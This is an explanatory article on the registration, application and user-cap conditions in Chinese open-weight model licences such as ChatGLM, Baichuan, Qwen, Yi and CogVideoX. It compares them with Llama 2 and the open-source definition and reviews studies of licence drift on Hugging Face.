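# Registration and user-cap conditions in Chinese open-weight model licences

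## What is a conditional model licence, and why did Chinese labs write them?

A conditional licence lets anyone download an AI model and use it for research, but sets conditions on some or all commercial use. A company may have to fill in a form, ask the developer for permission, or stay below a set number of users. In 2023 and 2024 many Chinese AI labs released models under such licences, including Zhipu AI (the ChatGLM and GLM-4 language models and the CogVideoX video generator), Baichuan, Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM), Alibaba Cloud (Qwen), 01.AI (Yi) and Kunlun Tech (Skywork).

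Baichuan-7B is a typical case. A former head of the search engine Sogou founded the startup Baichuan in April 2023, and the company opened a public page for the model on the code-sharing site GitHub on 14 June. Anyone could download everything for free, and the project's licence label was "apache-2.0", a licence that lets anyone sell what they build. But near the bottom of the page, Baichuan (2023) applied that licence only to the source code. A firm that wanted to use the model or anything derived from it commercially, for example in a customer-service bot, had to email the company, register, and apply for written authorisation.

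### Code and weights

The label and the small print don't contradict each other, because a downloadable model has two parts and Baichuan licensed them separately. The weights are the numbers that training produces. They hold what the model has learned, and they are the part a business wants. Baichuan-7B has 7,000,559,616 of them, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The code is ordinary software that loads the weights and runs or retrains the model, and Baichuan's code repository takes up less than 4 megabytes.

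Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence. It gives everyone a permanent, worldwide, free right to use, change, redistribute and sell the work, plus a licence to any patents that the contributors hold on it. People who pass the work on must keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The MIT licence does much the same in a few lines, without the explicit patent grant. Neither licence requires a company to identify itself to the author.

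So a reader who saw only "Apache 2.0" on a model's page could easily misunderstand the terms for the weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM-7B also had separate terms for code and weights. InternLM's *Update LICENSE in README* put the code under Apache 2.0 and directed commercial users of the weights to an application form. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at one point had an Apache 2.0 tag for the whole model. InternLM's *Update License* (2023) removed the tag on 14 August 2023. The tag may have been up for only a few hours, since InternLM (2023) made another licence edit the same day.

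Baichuan advertised a "more lenient open-source license, allowing for commercial purposes" in the English text of its model card (the page describing a model), but left out the application step. When the company released its next models, Baichuan 2, *Baichuan launches two AI-powered open-source LLMs* (Fan, 2023) reported that businesses could use them for free, again without mentioning that they had to apply first.

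### From research-only to conditional

Earlier licences were stricter. Tsinghua University's knowledge engineering group released GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022, according to the timeline in Tang's *GLM*. Zai's *The GLM-130B License* granted only a revocable right to use the weights for "non-commercial research purposes". (Zai, or Z.ai, is the later name of Zhipu, the company that grew out of the group.) The licence prohibited commercial, military and illegal use, along with any act that might undermine China's national security and unity. It gave businesses no way to apply for permission. Meta's first LLaMA model, from February 2023, was also for research only, as SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* records. Requiring a form or an emailed request was less strict than either of these licences, and Baichuan advertised the difference. Its model card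 contrasts Baichuan-7B with LLaMA, "which completely prohibits commercial use".

Zhipu loosened its terms in mid-July 2023. THUDM (2023), the Tsinghua group's Hugging Face account, posted a licence for ChatGLM2-6B on 25 June and replaced it on 14 July. The replacement, *The ChatGLM2-6B License* (ChatGLM2-6B Model Team), keeps the bans on military and illegal use but does not ban commercial use. The older ChatGLM-6B got matching terms in *The ChatGLM-6B License* (ChatGLM-6B Model Team). THUDM's *Update README* added a sentence to the older model's card allowing free commercial use once a company has completed a questionnaire.

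Four days later Meta released Llama 2, this time for commercial use. But under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a company needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion, if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users. The limit applied only to the calendar month before the release date of 18 July 2023, so a startup that grew past 700 million later would not need permission. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named a few companies that seemed to exceed the limit: Snapchat had reached 750 million users that year, forecasters expected TikTok to have 834 million, and WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016.

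| Date | Release or change | Commercial use of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | No |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | No |
| June 2023 | Baichuan-7B | After application |
| 14 July 2023 | New terms for ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM2-6B | Free after registration |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free, except for companies above 700 million monthly users |
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | Free below 100 million monthly users |
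| 4 September 2023 | New wording for InternLM-7B | Free after application |
| 6 September 2023 | Baichuan 2 | Free after application, below 1 million daily users |
| Late October 2023 | Skywork-13B | Under the lab's own licence |
| Early November 2023 | Yi | Under the lab's own licence |

Zhipu introduced its registration form before Meta published the Llama 2 licence, so at least one Chinese lab did not copy its terms from Llama 2, the obvious candidate for a template. Zhipu's form also has no user threshold, unlike the Llama 2 licence. Zhipu may still have been responding to Meta, since LongPort's *Big Model "Android Moment"* notes that reports of a coming commercial LLaMA had appeared the day before Zhipu's announcement.

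Baichuan-7B is probably early too, because the criticism of LLaMA only makes sense before Llama 2 came out. However, the application wording appears in a copy of the page from after 6 September, so the June date for that condition is likely but not certain. InternLM is harder to date because its model card existed by 7 July, but the application wording dates from an edit of 4 September.

Alibaba Cloud and Baichuan both introduced their user caps after Meta released Llama 2. Alibaba Cloud's cap works the same way as Meta's. Use is free below a set number of monthly users, and companies above it must request a licence. It is a fair guess that Alibaba Cloud borrowed the idea from Meta, although its announcement does not mention Meta.

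### Reasons for the conditions

The labs explained why they released their models but said very little about why they attached conditions. In an announcement reported by LongPort, Zhipu and the Tsinghua group said they wanted to support the growth of China's open-source model ecosystem. Alibaba Cloud quoted its chief technology officer, Jingren Zhou, as wanting to "enable more developers and SMEs to reap the benefits of generative AI". These would have been equally good reasons to publish the weights under Apache 2.0, so they don't explain the conditions. The motives for the registration forms and user caps therefore have to be inferred, partly from the clauses themselves and partly from what analysts thought Meta's motives were.

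The simplest explanation for a registration form is that it helps a lab find customers. The developer of a model on a download site sees little more than a download count. A lab that also sells hosted models and custom work would like to know which companies are building on its free model, and a form gives it a list of them. The GLM-130B licence gave a Google Groups address for questions, while the July 2023 ChatGLM licences gave a licensing address at the company, Zhipu. This change is only weak evidence that Zhipu was looking for customers, and Zhipu did not describe the form as a sales tool. A user cap can also bring in business, because it forces the largest users to negotiate. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, read Meta's clause this way and told Robison that it "encourages cooperation" from partners "too big to sue or buy".

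A second possible motive is to stop rivals from reselling the model. Anyone with enough servers can host open weights and charge for access, and a cloud company can probably do it more cheaply than the startup that paid for the training. The licence clauses are better evidence for this motive than for the first. The Baichuan 2 model card restricts commercial use to applicants who are not software or cloud service providers and who will not pass the licence on to third parties. Baichuan gave no reason for these conditions, but they were probably meant to block resale. Rajesh Kandaswamy of Gartner similarly guessed that Meta wanted Llama 2 to be widely used without helping its large competitors. Alibaba Cloud's cap of 100 million users fits this theory less well. It would apply to another large consumer internet company, but a hosting firm with a few thousand customers could resell Qwen-7B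 and stay far below the cap.

Regulation is the explanation most specific to China. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The rules cover anyone who offers AI-generated content to the public in mainland China, including through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), but not organisations that develop or use models without offering them to the public. A provider is responsible for the content its service generates. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

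Baichuan clearly had such duties in mind. AI Business' *Baichuan-13B* reports that in July the company urged users to keep its 13-billion-parameter model out of "internet services that have not undergone appropriate security review and filing". By the end of August, Baichuan had obtained the authorities' approval for its own models and opened them to the public. A lab in that position might well want a record of who was running its weights, in case an official asked.

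This explanation is incomplete, though. The measures do not explicitly require developers to register the people who download their weights. Zhipu and Shanghai AI Laboratory also directed English-speaking users to their forms, including foreign businesses with no service in China for the regulator to review. And a user cap does not track licensees that stay below it. Zhipu announced its form the day after the rules were published, which suggests a link, but that was also the day after the news about Meta. The regulator had circulated a draft since April, so labs could already anticipate the rules when Baichuan-7B came out in June.

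Liability was another concern, and Baichuan is the most open about it. On the Baichuan 2 model card, it refuses responsibility for data security problems, "public opinion risks" and any harm from misuse of the model. But a lab can disclaim liability without making users fill in a registration form. Apache 2.0 contains a disclaimer, as did the GLM-130B licence. Individual authorisation also gives the lab a named company that has agreed to the terms, and a revocable grant like ChatGLM's lets the lab withdraw permission if something goes wrong, whereas Apache 2.0's copyright grant is irrevocable. Caution about liability therefore gives a lab some reason to write its own licence, but no reason to set a threshold at 100 million users.

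These motives are compatible, and labs probably had different motives for different conditions. The resale theory has the best support, but only for Baichuan 2.

### The open-source objection

Most of these labs described their models as open source, but the licences did not meet the usual standard, the Open Source Definition. This is a list of ten criteria for software licences maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit. The fifth criterion prohibits discrimination against persons or groups, and a user cap violates it by giving large companies worse terms than everyone else. The sixth prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour, and gives a ban on using the program in a business as an example. Licences that allow research use for all but commercial use only on request impose a milder version of that restriction. ChatGLM's ban on military use also violates the sixth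 criterion.

The seventh criterion comes up less often but applies most directly to registration. It requires the rights in an open-source licence to pass to everyone who receives a copy, without any additional licence. If a developer fine-tunes Baichuan-7B and shares the result, each company that wants to use it commercially has to register with Baichuan. Apache 2.0 requires no such step, however many times the software is redistributed.

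People had already argued over whether Llama 2 was open source. Robison reports that open-source experts thought any limit on how people use software defies the term. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but thought it far more open than other leading models of the time. OpenUK (2023), a British industry body, backed the release and called it "open innovation". Chinese models have been judged similarly, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Baichuan* (2026) lists the Baichuan 2 licence as one that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise. The critics are right about the definition, and "open-weight" is the more accurate word.

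In the labs' defence, most small firms paid nothing. Zhipu charged no fee after registration, and Alibaba Cloud asked nothing of companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users. Lambert pointed out in July 2023 that ChatGPT had only recently reached that size. The Decoder's *Alibaba's cloud computing unit debuts two open-source AI language models* described Qwen-7B as the first large language model that a major Chinese tech company had opened up, so without a capped licence, the model might not have been available to download at all.

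Where a lab required an application, small users mostly faced paperwork and doubt. On 30 August 2023 a Hugging Face user, ycasc (2023), posted *你好,我想申请baichuan-7B的商业用途许可* ("Hello, I would like to apply for a commercial licence for baichuan-7B"). The user asked what the form's "application agent" field meant and whether a university could go in it, but the thread contains no reply.

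## How did registration and application work?

Registration and application were both steps a company had to complete before using a downloaded model commercially. A company that registered could go ahead once it had filled in a form, whereas one that applied had to wait for the licensor's decision and could be refused.

Neither registration nor application controlled the download. The sample code on the model cards for ChatGLM2-6B, Baichuan-7B and Skywork-13B fetches the weights by name from Hugging Face, with no approval step. A company could have a product running before filling in any form, and the lab had no technical means of noticing. The conditions therefore depended on their legal text and on how careful each company chose to be. This made it important where a lab wrote its condition, and Zhipu at first left its own out of the licence.

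### ChatGLM and the questionnaire

The ChatGLM2-6B Model Team's licence, which opened the model to businesses on 14 July 2023, does not mention a questionnaire or any kind of registration in either its Chinese or its English text. It defines the "Software" as the model's parameters and grants a worldwide, royalty-free and revocable copyright licence.

Companies could use the ChatGLM2-6B weights for free once they had filled in a questionnaire on the model card. The card lists four improvements over the first model, ChatGLM-6B. Three are technical, and the last is this "More Open License". THUDM made the same offer on the card for ChatGLM-6B, with a link to an online form on Feishu, a Chinese office-software service.

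A company that skipped the questionnaire could argue from the licence file that registration was not binding. The bottom of the model card directs users of the weights to the Model License, which grants permission to "you", meaning any user, without requiring any prior step. The team had also just rewritten the file to allow use by businesses, and could have made registration a condition then.

Zhipu could answer that the same people wrote both documents, and that a company that had read the card knew about the condition. The licence has no entire-agreement clause (a standard term excluding promises and conditions made elsewhere), so a court might treat the card as part of the offer. On the day of the licence edit, Zhipu also announced that commercial use was free after registration, which suggests that it meant the two documents to apply together.

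The company's argument looks stronger if it got the weights second-hand. The licence requires its own text to accompany every copy, but no such rule covers the model card, so a business that received ChatGLM2-6B from a partner might never have seen the questionnaire. It is much less clear whether the argument holds for a company that downloaded the model from the official page.

Zhipu may not have needed to win this argument, because the grant is revocable. The licence sets no grounds or notice period for revocation, so Zhipu could probably have told an unregistered company to stop. That would have affected only future use, and whether the company had already infringed would still depend on the status of the card. Filling in the questionnaire added little security, since the licence gave registered companies no firmer rights than anyone else.

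Zhipu added a registration requirement to the licence grant with GLM-4-9B in June 2024. *The glm-4-9b License* otherwise has the same basic structure as the ChatGLM2-6B licence. Academic research is free. Anyone who wants to use the models commercially must complete a registration form, and commercial use is then free if they follow the rest of the licence. An unregistered company could therefore no longer argue that the licence already covered its commercial use. The text does not provide for a review or give grounds on which Zhipu could refuse a registration.

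The form was now on Zhipu's own developer platform, where the company sells access to its models. This is consistent with Zhipu using registration to find customers, but it may simply have preferred to host its own forms.

The GLM-4 licence also imposes duties unrelated to registration. Anyone who distributes the models, or offers a product that uses them, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with glm-4" on a website, interface or similar place. Anyone who uses the models to train or improve another model, and releases that model, must start its name with "glm-4". These rules apply to researchers as well as businesses.

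Foreign users had to work from a rough translation. The Chinese text clearly requires commercial users to register, but the English sentence breaks off after "please do so here" and continues on a new line with "Complete registration". The Chinese naming rule covers fine-tuning, but the English version has "operate" instead of "fine-tune". The licence does not specify which version prevails. An English-speaking company could still work out that it had to register, but might well miss that the naming rule applied to its fine-tuned model.

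### Permission by email

Baichuan required more than Zhipu did. The small print for Baichuan-7B required companies to obtain written authorisation. For Baichuan-13B, in July 2023, Baichuan put the condition in the model's list of features. Under "Open-source, free, and commercially usable", it explains that developers must apply by email and receive official permission. The Chinese version makes this sound like a formality, since developers "need only" (仅需) apply by email and obtain permission, but a company had no commercial licence if Baichuan never replied.

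The card gives no criteria for approval, no deadline for a reply and no instructions on what to put in the email. On 17 July, donaldxu (2023) asked for the address and the format of the application in *请问怎么申请免费商用?要发到哪个邮箱* ("How do I apply for free commercial use? Which mailbox should I send it to?"). A Baichuan account replied the same day that the answer was in the model card, and closed the thread. The card gives the address but not the format. Some kind of form existed for Baichuan-7B by the end of August, because the unanswered question on Baichuan's Hugging Face page was about its "application agent" field.

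Baichuan also published a community licence for the 13B model, which its file list shows as Chinese and English PDFs alongside the weights. A company needed to keep track of the model card, the licence and its own written authorisation. Neither the model card nor the licence allowed commercial use without the authorisation, so Baichuan in effect decided case by case which businesses could use the model. It kept this system for Baichuan 2 and added a user cap. CogVideoX later also combined registration with a cap.

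InternLM is harder to classify because Shanghai AI Laboratory used a form, as Zhipu did, but described it as an application, as Baichuan did. In September 2023 the InternLM card linked to two forms on Tencent's survey service, one in English and one in Chinese, for companies that wanted "to apply for a commercial license". In the Chinese text, companies could likewise apply for authorisation (授权).

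The card did not list the information applicants had to supply or the grounds for refusal. On the wording alone, the lab could refuse, and a company that had heard nothing back would have been unwise to assume it had a licence. But the same passage described commercial use as free and allowed, and an online survey makes it easy to collect many answers without considering each one closely, so the lab may have approved nearly everyone.

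InternLM kept the arrangement for a later generation of models. Its model card for InternLM2.5-20B-Chat has the same sentence about the application form.

### Yi's instant licence

01.AI began with a rule like Baichuan's and replaced it with one closer to Zhipu's in less than three weeks. The company released its first two Yi models on 2 November 2023, according to the project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*. Version 2.0 of the *Yi Series Models License Agreement* (2023), dated 4 November, required commercial users to contact 01.AI in advance and obtain written authorisation. The Chinese text also required them to register, a step that the English text left out.

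On 15 November, 01.AI announced that it would change the commercial terms, and on 23 November it published version 2.1 under a new name, the *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023). A company now only had to email a completed registration form to get the commercial licence, and no longer needed written authorisation.

01.AI also put the form online. The *01.AI Yi Model Commercial License Application* (2023) promises the licence "immediately" to anyone who fills in the fields and submits them successfully. It asks for:

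- the name of the licensee
- a contact person who represents the company or organisation
- an email address
- a phone number
- a website or an individual's LinkedIn page, which is the only optional field
- the country or region, and the city
- the type of Yi model
- the specific commercial purpose, with a short description of the industry and use but no business secrets.

These fields would be useful both to a sales team and to a lab that expected questions from a regulator, so they don't show which motive mattered more. 01.AI asks for a company email address "to avoid affecting authorization", but does not explain how a private address would affect a licence that is granted automatically. Perhaps staff looked through the forms afterwards, or perhaps the phrase was left over from version 2.0. The form's list of models includes Yi-9B, which came out on 6 March 2024, so the form stayed in use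 for at least a few months.

In return for a quick licence, companies accepted a much longer contract. The commercial agreement attached to the form makes the licence permanent from the day the company sends the form. But the company must email 01.AI every two years to confirm that it wants to continue, and if it forgets, the licence ends automatically. 01.AI can also terminate the agreement by written notice in three situations:

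- The company breaks the agreement, infringes someone's rights or violates the law.
- The company starts or joins a lawsuit against 01.AI over the models.
- 01.AI reasonably judges that it has to terminate to comply with the law.

A company whose licence ends must stop using the Yi models and anything it has derived from them, and destroy its copies. A firm that missed an email could lose the right to use a version of Yi-34B it had spent months fine-tuning. These terms are still easier to plan around than Zhipu's, which allowed revocation without giving any grounds. The Yi community licence is also revocable, but the commercial agreement does not use that word, and under it, later changes to the terms do not affect rights a company already holds.

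The Yi licence also requires any product that a licensee offers to others to have "substantial additional functionality" beyond the Yi models themselves, and it bars licensees from using the models to develop substantially similar competing products. A hosting company that charged for access to an unchanged Yi-34B would struggle to meet the first requirement. The evidence that labs wanted conditions to block resale comes mainly from Baichuan 2, and these clauses are a second clear case. They also explain why 01.AI could stop vetting companies in advance, since it could still terminate resellers' licences later.

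OrionStar, a Chinese robotics company, used almost the same registration clause in its *Orion-14B模型商用授权申请* ("Orion-14B model commercial licence application") as 01.AI did in version 2.1 of the Yi licence. The wording matches almost word for word, except that OrionStar's clause has a different model name and form link and doesn't mention a separate commercial agreement. Either one company copied the other or they worked from the same template.

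### Skywork's missing form

Kunlun Tech did not require companies to submit a form to use Skywork-13B commercially. In the Chinese text of the October 2023 model card, Skywork tells companies that no further application is needed (无需再次申请) for commercial use if they read and follow the Skywork Community License. The English text omits this statement and only requires compliance with the licence. The card also sets no user threshold, but it leaves the detailed terms to the licence, so we can't rule out a limit on large companies from the card alone.

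The Skywork card also weakens regulation and liability as explanations for why other labs made companies register or apply. Kunlun Tech asks users not to put the model into internet services that lack a security review and filing, in nearly the same words as Baichuan used for its 13B model. It also disclaims responsibility for the same risks, including data security and public opinion. Both companies evidently had these concerns, but only Baichuan made businesses apply, so the concerns can't have been enough on their own to make a lab collect names. Baichuan either had another reason or was more cautious.

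### Refusal, revocation and governing law

The ChatGLM2-6B, GLM-4-9B and Yi licences are all governed by Chinese law, and Yi's specifies mainland law. Under Zhipu's licences, disputes go to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. 01.AI asks for friendly negotiation first, then a lawsuit in the court where it is located. This mattered most to foreign companies. A startup in Berlin could get a Yi licence in a few minutes, but it would have to challenge any revocation in a Chinese court if negotiation failed.

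The table covers commercial users, since none of these labs made researchers register or apply.

| Model | What a commercial user had to do | Could the lab refuse? | Revocable? | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B, from July 2023 | Complete a questionnaire (on the model card only) | No review mentioned | Yes | China |
| GLM-4-9B | Register online (in the licence) | No review mentioned | Yes | China |
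| Baichuan-7B and 13B | Apply by email and get written authorisation | Yes | Not on the model card | Not on the model card |
| InternLM-7B | Apply through an online form | Probably | Not on the model card | Not on the model card |
| Yi, version 2.0 | Contact 01.AI and get written authorisation | Yes | Yes | Mainland China |
| Yi, version 2.1 | Submit a form, then confirm every two years | No | Only on listed grounds, under the commercial agreement | Mainland China |
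| Skywork-13B | Follow the community licence, with no application | No application to refuse | Not on the model card | Not on the model card |

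## How did user caps work, and whom did the conditions bind?

The licences for Baichuan 2, Alibaba Cloud's largest Qwen models and Zhipu's CogVideoX-5B all had a user cap. Baichuan and Zhipu both set theirs at one million, but Baichuan counted people per day and Zhipu counted visits per month. Alibaba Cloud allowed 100 million people per month. A company therefore had to know what each lab counted to tell which models it was free to use.

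### What each lab counted

Baichuan 2 had the strictest terms of the three. Before a company applies for a commercial licence, Baichuan's model card asks it to confirm that:

- its own or its affiliates' service or product has fewer than 1 million daily active users (DAU)
- neither it nor any affiliate is a software service provider or a cloud service provider
- there is no possibility of it passing the licence on to third parties without Baichuan's permission.

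A company that met all these conditions, including the user cap, could apply for a licence by emailing the application materials, but it had no licence until it was approved. An approved company got a worldwide licence that it could not transfer or sublicense and that Baichuan could revoke.

The Baichuan 2 card does not limit the user count to the product that contains the model. On a plain reading, a bank with 2 million daily users of its mobile app would exceed the cap even if it wanted the model only for an internal tool with fifty users. The card also leaves open whether a group should add up the users of its separate products. The Chinese text refers to a daily average (日均), which the English text omits, and neither gives the averaging period.

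The term "software service provider" may exclude more companies than the user cap does. Read broadly, it covers anyone who sells software online, including many of the startups most likely to want a language model.

Alibaba Cloud asked much less of small companies. Its licence of 3 August 2023 for Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese), preserved in the public licence database ScanCode LicenseDB as *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023*, requires no form or email below the cap. A commercial user must request a licence if its "product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users" (MAU). The clause continues: "You cannot exercise your rights under this Agreement without our express authorization." This sentence seems to apply only to companies above the cap, since the licence elsewhere grants rights to anyone who accepts it, although read alone it would require everyone to ask first.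 There is no grace period, so a company whose product passes 100 million monthly users has no right to keep using the model until Alibaba Cloud agrees.

Unlike Llama 2's one-time limit, this cap applies whenever a product grows past it. The clause does not mention affiliates, whose users Meta's licence counted. A group with two separate apps of 60 million users each could argue that neither exceeds the cap. The licence does not define a monthly active user, so it is unclear whether someone who opens the app but never uses the AI feature counts as one.

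The cap clause stayed almost the same in the next version, dated 19 September 2024, but the rule on improving other models became looser. The 2023 licence prohibited using Qwen or its output to improve any other large language model, except Qwen's own derivatives. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* allows this, but developers who release the resulting model must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. Both versions let Alibaba Cloud terminate the licence for a breach but not at will, and both end it automatically if the user sues over intellectual property in the model.

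Some smaller Qwen models had stricter terms than the largest ones. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), dated 30 November, allows only research and evaluation, and companies of any size must request a licence for commercial use. In the Qwen2.5 generation, the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model still had a research licence, while the 1.5B and 7B models were under Apache 2.0, according to *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026). *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) lists the 72B model under the capped Qwen licence. A startup with ten customers could therefore build on the 72B model without contacting anyone, but had to request a licence before selling a product that used the 3B. The 2023 research licence gives no reason for its restriction. One guess is that Alibaba Cloud hoped to sell licences to device makers, since a 3B model is small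 enough to run on a phone.

Zhipu's licence for CogVideoX combined registration with a cap. As recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB's *The CogVideoX License 2024*, it requires a company to first register online for a free "basic commercial license". The "number of service users (visits)" for the company's commercial activities must not exceed 1 million visits a month. Above that, the company must contact Zhipu's business team for further licences. The recorded text has no term on whether the company may keep the service running during negotiations.

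The phrase "service users (visits)" equates users with visits, but someone who opens a video tool every day for a month is one user who makes about thirty visits. The limit is stated in visits, so counting visits is the safer reading. Which visits count is less clear, because "your commercial activities" could mean the video tool or everything the company sells. The database lists the licence under "Non-Commercial", although registered companies can use the model commercially. A firm that screened models by that category alone would reject CogVideoX-5B unnecessarily.

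The cap applied only briefly to the smaller CogVideoX-2B. Zhipu moved the 2B model to Apache 2.0 when it released the 5B model, according to the announcement in Volcengine's *CogVideoX*.

| | Baichuan 2 | Capped Qwen models | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Below 1 million DAU | Up to 100 million MAU | Up to 1 million visits a month |
| Whose users or visits | The company's and its affiliates' | "Your product or service" | "Your commercial activities" |
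| Step below the limit | Apply by email and get approval | None | Register online |
| Step above the limit | None on the model card | Request a licence | Contact the business team |
| Revocable? | Yes | No, but the lab can terminate for breach | Yes |

### One app under three licences

Suppose a company runs a photo-sharing app with 4 million monthly users, of whom 1.2 million open it on an average day. It wants to add a chatbot and a video generator, and it expects the video feature to get 1.5 million visits a month.

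A company whose app has 1.2 million daily users is over Baichuan 2's limit, so it can't use the model for a chatbot on the standard terms, even if only a few thousand people use the chatbot. Moving the chatbot into a small subsidiary would not help, since Baichuan counts affiliates. The company could ask for a special deal, or apply for the older Baichuan-13B, whose model card has no user cap. Even if the app shrank to 900,000 daily users, the company would still need Baichuan's approval, which Baichuan might refuse on the grounds that the company is a software service provider.

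A company with 4 million monthly users can use Qwen2.5-72B commercially without requesting a separate licence, because the cap is 100 million. It still has to follow the rest of the licence, for instance by giving a copy of the agreement to anyone it passes the model on to. To use the cheaper Qwen2.5-3B, it would have to request a commercial licence first.

For the video feature, the company must register with Zhipu before it can use CogVideoX-5B commercially. It also needs a further licence because the feature gets 1.5 million visits a month. The licence states the limit in visits, so the company would have a weak case for counting people instead, even if each person visits twice a month and the feature has only 750,000 users. On the broadest reading of "commercial activities", the whole app counts, and its 1.2 million daily users make at least 36 million visits in a 30-day month. The company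 could avoid the question by using CogVideoX-2B.

The two language-model caps also differ widely in this example. On a given day, 30% of the app's monthly users are active, so Baichuan's cap equals about 3.3 million monthly users, a thirtieth of Alibaba Cloud's. The gap depends on how often people use the app. If only 5% of a tax app's monthly users opened it on a given day, Baichuan's cap would equal 20 million monthly users.

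### Models built on other models

Developers often fine-tune a model and publish the result as a derivative model. The derivative contains most of what the original learned, so the original lab's conditions generally apply to it too. The application rule on Baichuan's model card explicitly covers commercial use of Baichuan 2 "or its derivatives". A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned version still needs its own approval, because an approved developer cannot sublicense.

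Alibaba Cloud's licence gives more freedom to a developer who modifies the model and passes it on. The developer owns the modifications and may put different terms on them, but must give recipients the original agreement and cannot waive Alibaba Cloud's rights in the underlying model. If someone publishes a fine-tuned Qwen-72B under the MIT licence, the MIT terms therefore cover only their own changes, and a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users would still need Alibaba Cloud's permission to use the model.

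Commercial users of a derivative model could need more than one licence. According to the Hugging Face page for Yi-Ko, a Korean version of 01.AI's Yi, they must get a Yi licence from 01.AI and then email Yi-Ko's developer for a separate Yi-Ko licence. 01.AI's form gave a licence immediately, so the second request could easily take longer than the first.

Sailor, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, is built on Qwen and kept its original terms. Its licence file is Alibaba Cloud's research licence, so a business that wanted to use a Sailor model under that file had to ask Alibaba Cloud for permission, not Sailor's developers.

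Alibaba was itself subject to another company's licence conditions with CogVideoX-Fun, a modified version of CogVideoX from its machine-learning platform, PAI. The model page, Alibaba PAI's *CogVideoX Fun V1.5 5b InP*, puts the project as a whole and the 2B model under Apache 2.0, but keeps the main component of the 5B model under the CogVideoX licence. A company that got the 5B model from Alibaba therefore had to register with Zhipu, a competitor of Alibaba's, and count its visits. Anyone who read only the Apache 2.0 line would miss these conditions, as with Baichuan-7B, which has separate licences for its code and weights.

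### How often the terms disappeared

These developers kept the upstream terms, but many others on Hugging Face change or omit them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public metadata of 1.86 million models and compared the licence labels of parent and child models. The label changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, mostly from restrictive licences towards more permissive ones. This figure includes harmless changes, such as a switch from Apache 2.0 to MIT, so it is not a rate of violations.

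*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used automatic rules to check 908,449 models for licence problems. It found "license drift", where a derivative's terms diverge from those of its ancestors, in 8.05% of fine-tuning links. Missing licences were much more common among adapters, small files of extra weights that work only with the original model, and 56.67% of these had no licence information. That is probably less harmful than it sounds, because a user normally has to download the original model too and can see its licence there.

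*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. The study covered 317,133 language models and traced how licences changed along chains of derivatives. It found that 34.8% of licence patterns were incompatible, most often because a derivative of a non-commercial model allowed commercial use. The share rose to 36.8% when the researchers used machine learning to fill in missing labels. These are shares of patterns, so they don't mean that a third of all derivative models broke a licence.

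Licence labels change even more often when developers put models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python code that runs popular Hugging Face models, then compared each project's licence with the model's. They counted violations in 128,568 of 362,424 links, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of those cases, a model with an AI-specific licence was used in a project with a permissive licence.

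The result depends heavily on the rules for deciding what conflicts. The rate fell to 3.2% with a compatibility table based on the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that their rules are better because the older tables omit AI-specific restrictions. That is a good reason to distrust the low figures, but 35.5% may be too high. Many projects contain only code that downloads the weights, and a developer can put that code under MIT without relicensing the model. Under the 2023 Qwen licence, for example, the duty to pass on the agreement applies to people who distribute the model or a derivative.

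A follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In chains where every licence was known, AI-specific licences were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, had such a licence, but of the 321 applications that used it and had known licences, 314 dropped the label.

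None of these numbers measures compliance with the Chinese conditional licences. The twenty licences in Laufer and colleagues' map of changes include Meta's and Google's but none from a Chinese lab. Hugging Face tags Baichuan 2's licence as "other", which Jewitt and colleagues treat as unknown in their 2026 study. Labels can also be wrong. A copy of Baichuan2-7B-Base on Baidu's AI Studio is labelled Apache 2.0, but the text below the label still requires approval by email. Even a correct label would not show whether a company had registered or how many users it had.

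### Enforcement

The licence studies measure labels, so they don't show how many applicants the labs refused or approved, or whether any lab went to court. A high rate of dropped labels does not make the conditions void. Jewitt and colleagues cite a case in which the Court of Milan held that a company lost its rights under an open-source software licence by breaking its terms, so its commercial distribution was infringement. That ruling would not bind a court in Beijing or Hangzhou, but it shows that breaking a widely ignored kind of obligation can still lead to liability.

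Nvidia offered Baichuan 2's 13B chat model through a free trial API on its own cloud, although Baichuan's standard terms exclude cloud service providers from commercial use. NVIDIA's page *baichuan2-13b-chat* states that Baichuan's community licence governs the model. Nvidia may have had separate permission or considered a free trial non-commercial. The page mentions neither, so the listing is not evidence that Baichuan tolerated a breach.

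A lab had little chance of noticing a small company that didn't submit a registration form, but user caps were easier to check because they were aimed at companies with large consumer apps. These companies often publish their user numbers, and they have lawyers who read licences and enough money to be worth suing. The conditions also legally applied to a two-person startup, but it had much less reason to fear a lawsuit.
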